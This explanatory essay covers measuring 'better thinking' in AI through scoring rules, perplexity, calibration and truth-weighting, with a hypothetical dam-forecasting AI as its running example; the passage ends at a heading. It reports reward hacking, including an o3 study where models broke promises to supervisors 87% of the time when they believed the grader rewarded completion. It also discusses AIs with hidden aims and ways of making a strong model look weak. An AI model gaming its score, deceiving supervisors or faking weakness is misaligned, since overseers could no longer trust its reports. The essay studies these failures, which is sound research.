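# Better thinking as a measurable goal for an AI

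## What it would mean to make better thinking an AI's goal

Developers usually train an artificial intelligence (AI) system toward a narrow goal, such as winning a game, labeling pictures, or answering customers. Some proposals set the broader goal of thinking better. An AI that achieved this would have an accurate picture of the world, predict what will happen in it, and act on it effectively. Yudkowsky (2002) gave an early version of this description in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, writing that intelligence is an evolutionary advantage because it lets its owners "model, predict, and manipulate reality". Training such a system would require a quantity that increases as its thinking improves, and it is not obvious that such a quantity exists.

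Suppose a water authority installs an AI at a dam above a town. Every hour the AI receives readings from gauges along the river, the snow depth in the hills and the weather forecast. It publishes a forecast of the river's height at the town bridge for the next day, and it sets the dam's gates. To do this well, it has to represent the river, which means some pattern of numbers inside it must track how full the reservoir is, how wet the soil is and how long released water takes to reach the bridge. It has to predict the river, for instance by giving a 70% chance that the water passes four metres tomorrow. It also has to control the river by letting water out today so that the reservoir has room for tomorrow's storm.

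A system can have one of these abilities without another. A program that always forecasts "same as yesterday" is fairly accurate in settled weather but represents nothing about snow or soil. A float that opens a gate whenever the reservoir passes a mark controls the water without forecasting anything. Less obviously, a system can predict the water level well but be unable to control it well. In the dam's records, open gates and high water go together because the human operators opened the gates when storms came. A forecaster can use that pattern to predict accurately for years and still be badly wrong about what would happen if someone opened the gates on a dry day.

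Yudkowsky ranked abilities of this kind by how tightly they bind a model to reality. In a sensory binding, something in the model corresponds to something outside it, as a stored number might correspond to the reservoir's level. A predictive binding yields correct forecasts. A decisive binding lets the system work out the effects of several available actions, such as three gate settings, and pick the best. With a manipulative binding, which is tighter still, the system starts from a desired future and invents the steps towards it, such as a week's schedule of openings that no operator has tried. The weaker bindings are easier to fake. A programmer may imagine a match between the model's numbers and the river. He argued that usefulness is "a stronger and more reliable test of truth ...". A test of usefulness can still be cheated, though, and it also raises the question of who finds the result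 useful.

### Training on a score and wanting the score

The authority wants an AI that understands the river, but it has to train the AI on something measurable. Suppose it trains the AI to reduce the average gap between its forecasts and the readings of the gauge at the bridge. That gap is the *objective*, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the authority wants. If silt builds up around the gauge until it reads ten centimetres too high, an AI that learns to add the gauge's error to its forecasts will score better than one that forecasts the river's level correctly. Improving the score without improving what it stands for is called *gaming*, or reward hacking.

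In reinforcement learning, a method behind much current training, the system tries something and a grader (an automatic process that scores outputs) returns a number, the *training reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal settings to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. This procedure doesn't directly set the reward as the system's *final goal*, which is what an agent pursues for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

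*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to high-scoring behaviour. Very different patterns could produce the same excellent forecasts. One dam AI might pursue the score itself. Another might want influence over the region's water for decades to come, and forecast well because the authority would replace a bad forecaster. A third might have no overarching aim, only a set of habits that each raised its score in some kind of weather. The essay adds that when the reward is flawed, as with the silted gauge, the motive the developers intended is not the one that scores highest. That motive may survive anyway, because training seldom pushes behaviour all the way to the highest possible score.

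Systems that behave alike are hard to tell apart by watching them, so Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

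More training on rewards had made the model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. This is good evidence that a system can come to pursue its score, but it does not show that the score has become a final goal, because the method cannot distinguish a system that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Similarly, a low forecast error at the dam does not show whether the system values low error for its own sake or as a means to some other aim.

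### Why accuracy looks like the easier target

To specify which outcomes the dam AI should aim for, the authority would have to write down how many flooded cellars outweigh a failed harvest, whether harm to trout matters, and how to weigh next year against the next fifty. People disagree about these things, and few could state even their own view in full. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's river without settling these questions, by comparing it with what the river does.

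*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) builds a design, the Scientist AI, around this hope. Its predictor is trained towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement deserves given the evidence and some starting assumptions. The design is meant to keep the predictor from merely repeating what people say. Its training data would record that a bulletin *said* the river would crest at five metres, which stays true even if the bulletin was wrong. Separate hidden variables represent whether the river actually did, and the training favours explaining what people said over imitating it. The paper claims that this rewards accuracy and honesty together, but acknowledges that average calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen) is not the only thing to check.

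Accuracy can be checked mainly where the answer comes soon. A daily forecast can be checked within a day, but it might take thirty years to learn whether a recommendation to raise a dam wall was right. The research organisation Ought observed in *Our Mission* that people value thinking because it leads to better plans and outcomes, and that these make for sparse and delayed rewards.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that move the world towards preferred outcomes. Predictions, unlike values, can be scored against what happens, given a rule under which forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities. Two good forecasters with the same information will therefore tend towards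 the same forecast. In their example, a webcam points at the sky, and almost any competent system will expect the next frame to be blue, grey or dark, while none will expect plaid.

Two people can be equally good at steering and still steer toward different outcomes. For example, two expert controllers at the dam, one working for the farmers downstream and one for the town, might agree to the centimetre on what Friday's storm will bring. The farmers' controller keeps the reservoir full for the summer, while the town's controller empties half of it tonight. No measurement of the river will show that either has made a mistake, because they disagree only about the goal.

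Yudkowsky and Soares back this up with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. In their rough statement of it, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources by its own lights or acts as if it had probabilities and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Such an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

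$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Observations of the river can correct $P$. They cannot correct $u$. This makes for different engineering problems, since more data and computing power will often repair a bad forecast, whereas a stronger controller with the wrong destination simply gets there more reliably. "Accuracy converges; steering does not," as they put it.

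The line between prediction and steering is a little less clean than the slogan suggests. Skill at steering is partly objective, as they grant in a footnote, since an instructor can teach driving without knowing where the pupil will go. Prediction also involves choices that reality does not settle. Measuring the river can show whether a forecast for the bridge was accurate, but nothing in the river determines whether to forecast the water level at the bridge, the number of trout or the price of hay. Good forecasting also takes some steering, such as deciding where to put the next gauge.

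### Neighbours of better thinking

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines *epistemic goals* as "objectives related to knowledge, understanding and truth", such as acquiring and developing information and avoiding error. Forecasting the river and mapping its bed are epistemic goals, but keeping the town dry is not. Better thinking is broader, because it also includes acting well on what one knows. Epistemic goals can also conflict with each other. An AI could avoid every error by never issuing a forecast, but it would gather less information than one that forecasts each stream in the valley and makes some mistakes. The paper describes a similar conflict within a single user, whose wish for a quick answer can get in the way of a deeper understanding later.

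Intelligence, in the best-known formal definition, is something else again. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) discuss in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, equate it with "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". For an agent $\pi$ they write

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi,$$

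where $E$ is the set of all environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment in the total. A dam AI that can handle one river and nothing else scores low, however much its thinking about that river improves. Somebody also has to choose the weights. The researchers whom Oldenburg and colleagues group as pluralists deny that any single scale could rank a desert ant's navigation against a nutcracker's memory for buried seeds.

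Truthfulness and honesty concern what a system says. A statement is truthful if it matches the world, even if it was a lucky guess, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Suppose a silted gauge reads 4.1 metres when the river stands at 4.0. If an AI trusts the gauge and reports 4.1, its report is honest but false. If it has worked out the fault and still reports 4.1 because its grader checks the gauge, the report is also dishonest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why this is a problem for developers. They can reward true answers about things they can observe, but they may have no access to the system's beliefs, and a system trained this way may still behave dishonestly outside the conditions of its training.

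Truth-seeking is reasoning that moves a system's beliefs towards the truth, even when the truth contradicts its earlier beliefs. A truth-seeking AI at a dam would notice that two gauges disagree and ask for someone to inspect the one it had relied on for years. Marchal and colleagues judge that agents still pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as satisfying a reward signal, rather than for its own sake. Better thinking requires truth-seeking but not honesty, since an AI could understand the river perfectly and still lie about it.

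### What a measure has to do

To turn better thinking into an objective, developers need a measure of it that they can compute often during training without using too many resources. The measure has to track how well the system thinks, and it has to keep doing so once the system is being trained to improve its score.

Ordinary care over definitions misses the last demand. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes four tests for a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but would fail on similarity. Together, the tests cover fairly well whether a measure can be computed and whether it tracks what it is meant to measure, but they don't cover whether it still does so once someone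 trains to score well on it.

A proposal from November 2026 meets the demands unevenly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a body of text (lower is better). Developers can compute it, and OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress.

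Perplexity leaves out a good deal, however. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight reasoning models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than better prediction, probably the training that follows the prediction stage. If governments or companies limited how low perplexity could go in order to slow AI down, developers would have a strong incentive to work on improvements that perplexity doesn't measure. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and he is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

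Training an AI directly on a score can create the same kind of gap. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) examined expert-annotated records of the steps language models took as they searched for information before answering. Reinforcement learning had made the answers more accurate without making the reasoning better grounded in evidence. The problem is worse for steering. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no simple, ungameable measure of whether an AI is trying to reach the destination that people want. The dam AI, which controls both the forecast and the gates, could lower its forecast error by holding the river at the same height every day it can. It would score almost perfectly in all but the worst weather while learning very little about floods.

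## Prediction: scoring beliefs against what happens

Suppose the water authority disconnects the dam AI from the gates, so that its forecasts no longer affect the river, and asks it only for the chance that the water will pass four metres tomorrow. The AI answers 80%, and the river rises to 4.2 metres. The authority cannot tell from that one result whether 80% was a better answer than 60% or 95%. To find out, it needs a few hundred such days and the right scoring formula, which is not the most natural one.

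### Why a forecaster learns to overstate

The natural idea is to reward the AI in proportion to the number it gave to what actually happened. With no limit on the numbers, as *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* points out, the AI will learn to give an astronomically large number to every possibility. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100% stops that, but a fault remains. Let $p$ be the probability the AI really assigns to a high river and $q$ the probability it reports. Its expected reward is

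$$p\,q + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q .$$

This is a straight line in $q$ that slopes upward whenever $p$ is above one half, so the best report is then 100%. An AI that believes the chance is 80% and reports 80% scores 0.68 on average: 0.64 from the days when the river is high and 0.04 from the days when it isn't. The supplement gives 0.64 because it leaves out the second part. If the AI reports 100%, it scores 0.80 on average. An AI trained this way would give the same report for a probable flood and a nearly certain one, so the town could not tell them apart.

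A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. This removes the incentive to overstate. The two most common rules are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and the logarithmic score. Both are treated here as losses, so lower is better.

The Brier loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Its expected value is

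$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely receives an average penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

The log loss is $-\ln$ of the probability placed on what happened, with expected value $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which again holds only at $q = p$. When $p$ is 80%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.50, while a report of 99% has an expected loss of 0.93. A report of 100% has an infinite expected loss, because the event the AI called impossible happens one time in five.

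### What singles out the logarithm

There are infinitely many proper rules, but the log score stands out because it gives the same total however someone divides the question. Suppose the AI gives a storm an 80% chance and gives the river a 50% chance of passing four metres if the storm comes. Both things happen. If "storm and high river" is scored as one question, the AI gave it a probability of 40%, for a log loss of 0.916. If the storm and the river are scored separately, the losses are 0.223 and 0.693, which add up to the same 0.916. The Brier loss is 0.36 for the single question but 0.29 for the pair.

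If the loss is a continuous function $f$ of the probability placed on what happened, and $f(ab) = f(a) + f(b)$ for any two probabilities $a$ and $b$, then it must have the form $f(q) = -k\ln q$. Properness makes the constant $k$ positive. The second forecast has to take the first answer into account, as it does here. Storms and high water tend to occur together, so multiplying their overall chances would not give the AI the chance of both.

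The log score also depends only on the probability given to the true answer. For questions with three or more possible answers, it is the only smooth proper rule with this property, apart from versions that rescale it or add a constant. This makes it easy to compute, but it leaves out information that a user may care about, which matters for language models.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which days are riskier. Suppose the river passes four metres on 40 days out of 100, and a forecaster gives a 40% chance every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the event happens as often as predicted, but nobody could use them to decide which days to move the cars.

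In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score in a way that separates these qualities. Group the $N$ forecasts by the probability stated. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, let $\bar o_k$ be how often the event happened in that group, and let $\bar o$ be how often it happened overall. Then the mean Brier loss equals

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

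Resolution is how well the forecaster separates the days when the event is likely from those when it isn't. The last term depends only on how often the river is high. For the lazy forecaster, the first two terms are zero and the loss is 0.24. A second forecaster says 80% on fifty days, 35 of which have a high river, and 20% on the other fifty, five of which do. Its forecasts are off by ten percentage points in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.01. Its resolution is 0.09, so its loss is 0.16, and it is much more useful than the lazy forecaster despite being worse calibrated.

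Calibration alone is therefore a bad objective, because an AI could achieve perfect calibration by always predicting the average. Researchers still often report it separately as the *expected calibration error*, the average unsquared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The lazy forecaster has an error of 0, and the useful one has an error of 0.10.

### When proper rules disagree

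Proper scoring rules all favor the same ideal forecast, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen. Forecaster A gave each event a 65% chance, while Forecaster B gave nine of them a 99% chance and the other 0.1%.

| | Mean Brier loss | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.700 |

B has the better Brier score, and A has the better log score. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score doesn't help, because every event happened. The uncertainty and resolution terms are therefore zero, and the whole Brier score is calibration error for both A and B.

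The statistician Mark Schervish explained such disagreements in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Consider a household deciding whether to lay sandbags. The sandbags cost a fraction $c$ of the damage they would prevent, so it pays to lay them whenever the chance of a flood is above $c$. If the forecast is below that threshold and the flood comes, the household loses $1-c$ more than it had to. If the forecast is above it and no flood comes, the household wastes $c$. Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, a proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of these avoidable costs over all thresholds. For a forecast $q$ it equals

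$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc \ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Choosing a scoring rule means choosing the weights $w(c)$. The Brier score has $w(c) = 2$ everywhere. The log score has $w(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 100 at a threshold of 1% and grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 or 1.

For any threshold between 0.1% and 65%, A's forecasts lead to the right action all ten times, while B's fail once. Between 65% and 99%, A's fail every time and B's still fail once. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so A's failures in the upper range give it the worse score. The log score puts heavy weight on cheap precautions against unlikely disasters, which B's failed forecast led the household to skip. About two thirds of B's log loss comes from thresholds below 10%, compared with a fifth of its Brier loss.

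*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* concludes that there is roughly one really good way to evaluate predictions. That's true for someone who wants scores to add up when a question is split. It is less true for a town with a particular decision to make, because the log score doesn't reflect which decisions matter to the town. The point that good forecasters converge still holds, since the true probabilities are optimal under every proper scoring rule.

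### Predicting text

The largest use of the log score is in language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, a model reads a huge body of text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model placed some probability on "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that number, averaged over all the tokens in the text:

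$$L = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $q$ is the model's probability for it given the tokens before it. $L$ is called cross-entropy, log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2, or a loss of 0.693, means that each token is on average as hard for the model to predict as a fair coin toss.

The same loss also measures how well the model can compress text. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem implies that an efficient code can use about $-\log_2 q$ bits for a token the model gave probability $q$, so likely tokens get short codes. A receiver with the same model can reverse the process to recover the text. A loss of 0.90 comes to 1.30 bits per token and a loss of 0.70 to 1.01 bits, so the better predictor produces a smaller file.

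Pachocki bases the case for perplexity on this equivalence. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor. The argument is somewhat convincing, because a model predicts the next line of a program better if it has worked out what the program is for, so training needs no separate reward for understanding.

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because some text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer's choice between `total` and `sum` may follow no pattern. The expected log loss is this unpredictability plus the model's avoidable error. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable, so we can't tell what fraction of the avoidable error a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 removes.

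### Loss as a measure of intelligence

OpenAI's thirteen measurements run from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to its models of late 2026. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) rose by about 2% a year at first and then by about 17% a year. Extrapolating, Pachocki expects models to gain new transformative capabilities as they enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those capabilities will be.

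The bend in the line has several possible causes. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time to one model around March 2026. If so, the steep part shows OpenAI catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but worries that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

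Ord also objected that the test text is code, on which newer models train more heavily. Ivanov checked this on 19 open-weight models, using code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix, all from after the models' training. The models' perplexities on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly affected the results. Together, perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

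Loss also misses a lot. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although in those almost three years OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training and learned to reason at length before answering. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but observes that it measures only the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the comparison figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, at 0.876, and scores 137. Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, even though o3 is better at solving problems.

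Prediction loss can also shift without a matching shift in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two capability indices. Researchers at METR suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

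Part of the gap arises because the log score depends only on the probability given to the right answer, not on how the rest is spread over the wrong ones. Suppose one model puts 40% on the right option of a multiple-choice question and 20% on each of three wrong ones, so it picks correctly. Another puts 40% on the right option, 45% on one wrong option and the rest elsewhere, so it picks incorrectly. Both have the same log loss. Chen finds a larger omission in definitions of intelligence as predictive ability. They don't explain how a prediction leads to useful behaviour, so Chen adds a second ability, benefiting from one's predictions.

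Log loss is also hard to compare between developers, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Splitting a text into more tokens leaves its total log loss unchanged in principle, but lowers the loss per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's loss per token therefore looks lower, which dividing by characters instead would fix. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the datasets varied, they compared the models on benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better methods 3.7 times,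 so data, which makes losses hard to compare, was also the larger source of progress.

Finally, a high loss is easier to fake than a low one. Lowering the loss on text that a model has never seen generally requires better prediction of that kind of text, whereas raising it is trivial. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Under a cap on how low the loss may go, a developer could use such a trick to make a strong model appear weak. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would catch the crude versions, but that it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating. They still favour such a cap as one part of a wider set of limits.

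### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training on log loss tends to make a model's probabilities match how often its predictions are right, but later training can undo this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the pretrained model on a set of multiple-choice questions, and 0.074 after later training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to both stages of training. Some facts in the pretraining data follow no pattern. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from other facts, and it probably won't retain the date reliably if it appears only once in the training text. The paper proves that, for facts like these, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about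 20% of the birthdays wrong.

The second cause is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.05 points on average, while saying "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

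Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t .$$

At a threshold of 50%, a mistake loses one point, and the two models would score −51 and −4 per hundred questions. In Schervish's terms, this test checks one decision threshold, while a proper scoring rule covers all of them. But existing benchmarks could adopt the test without asking models for probabilities.

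### Training on calibration and on outcomes

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do ask for probabilities. Their model reasons, gives an answer and then states its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. The reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Both parts are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score, because it has chosen the question on which its forecast counts. With both, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right does best to report $q = p$, and expects $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. That always rises with $p$, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right.

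Replacing the Brier term with the log score would give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that is 50% sure of its answer and reports that honestly has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693, which is below zero, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets exactly zero. The deliberately wrong answer is the better choice whenever the model's confidence is below about 65%. The log score's unlimited penalty works well when the questions are set from outside, but it causes this problem when the system chooses what it is scored on.

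Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Training on correctness alone gave 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62% accuracy and an error of 0.03. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. It also fell on kinds of questions absent from training, but only to about 0.21. The model learned some general skill at judging its own answers, but much of the gain was specific to the kinds of questions it had practised.

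Those questions had known answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model with 14 billion parameters to predict events. They used about 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and another 100,000 that a language model had generated from news, and they kept later information from the model. The reward was the Brier score once the outcome was known. This signal is noisy, since a well-judged 70% forecast scores badly three times in ten, and standard algorithms handled it poorly. The researchers changed one algorithm so that it no longer divided each reward by the spread of rewards on that question, a step that makes a huge error count little more than a small one. They also had to penalise gibberish and missing explanations, which the Brier score doesn't measure.

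Averaging seven forecasts from the trained model gave a Brier loss of 0.193, statistically indistinguishable from that of OpenAI's much larger o1. The averaged forecasts had a calibration error of 0.042, clearly lower than o1's. Under a simple betting rule, the trained model would have made $127, compared with $92 for o1. So training on outcomes can make a small model forecast about as well as a much larger one, at least on the kinds of questions that markets and newspapers cover.

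The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier loss of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear projection had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By that projection, the best AI and human forecasters are now about level, though a trend line is weaker evidence than a head-to-head result.

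Even a tie would need careful interpretation. Some of the models' entries on ForecastBench include the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and a model can forecast well by repeating that price with almost no thought. The average score also depends on the mix of questions, since a model that excels at predicting share prices a week ahead may be no help in predicting floods a year ahead.

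## Importance: deciding which truths count

Suppose the water authority has to choose between two forecasters. One predicts floods well and trout numbers badly, and the other does the reverse. Even after years of results, the ranking depends on how much floods and trout each count. A forecaster's total loss is

$$L=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss on question $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that question. Leaving a question out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

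One argument is that accuracy alone does not define a goal. A total score needs a set of questions and a weight for each. The facts determine the answers, but not which questions to include or how much weight to give them, so whoever builds the score has to make a value judgement about what matters.

The first premise matters only where there is a trade-off. If one forecaster is at least as accurate as another on every question, it is at least as good under any weights. A system with unlimited computing power could also give the best available forecast on every question, which under a proper scoring rule minimises the total loss for all positive weights. Real systems have to divide their effort, so the weights determine what they become good at. Say the dam AI can run 100 simulations a day, and its loss on each subject is one divided by the number of simulations it runs on it. With equal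 weights, the best split is 50 for floods and 50 for trout. If floods weigh nine times as much, the best split is 75 for floods and 25 for trout.

### Counting truths

Counting every truth equally would avoid the need to choose weights, but it would give the dam AI no reason to study floods. Floods are hard to study, whereas the AI could point a camera at the riverbank, measure blades of grass, and collect thousands of easily checked truths an hour.

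Many philosophers conclude from examples of trivial truths that inquiry must aim at something besides truth, such as importance. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor, 2012) collects their examples. William Alston observed that someone who only wanted to multiply truths could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compared the true beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing sensations. The scientific beliefs seem better to have.

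Treanor replies that these examples rely on counting sentences, and that sentences don't contain equal amounts of truth. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only about the daughter. Sentences without an "and" can differ in this way too, since "John is a bachelor" conveys more than "John is male". Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by passing the bottle round and counting the swigs. A sentence about how stars form may contain more truth than one about the distance between two grains of sand. If so, preferring the first doesn't show that we want anything besides truth.

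Counting truths also runs into trouble when there are infinitely many of them. In *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, Treanor imagines someone who believes, of each point on a one-inch line, that it is a point. That person already has infinitely many true beliefs, so learning the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would not increase the number. Treanor proposes that we do better as our picture of the world becomes more like the world. Suppose three robots have to represent the cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. The first represents it as a deflating football, the second as a mountain of the wrong rock covered in mayonnaise, and the third gets everything right except that the peak is a millimetre too low. Each robot has infinitely many true beliefs about the place and infinitely many false ones, but the third clearly represents it best.

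If Treanor is right, the weights may come from reality after all, because some truths would add more to the similarity than others. But he grants that there is no good theory of what this similarity is, so nobody can yet train an AI on it. It also isn't obvious that similarity would favour truths about floods over truths about grass, since a valley contains a lot of grass. Treanor's reply defeats the quick argument from telephone directories, but it doesn't give the water authority a usable score.

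Errors need a weight too. Treanor discusses an analogy from the philosopher Wayne Riggs, in which one factory inspector passes a single working widget and no defective ones, while another passes 90,000 working widgets and 10,000 defective ones. If each truth (a working widget) earns one point, the second inspector scores higher unless each error (a defective one) loses about nine points. Kalai and colleagues proposed a grading scheme for language models in which someone has to choose a confidence threshold, and a threshold of 90% sets the same nine-point penalty.

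### Measuring distance from the truth

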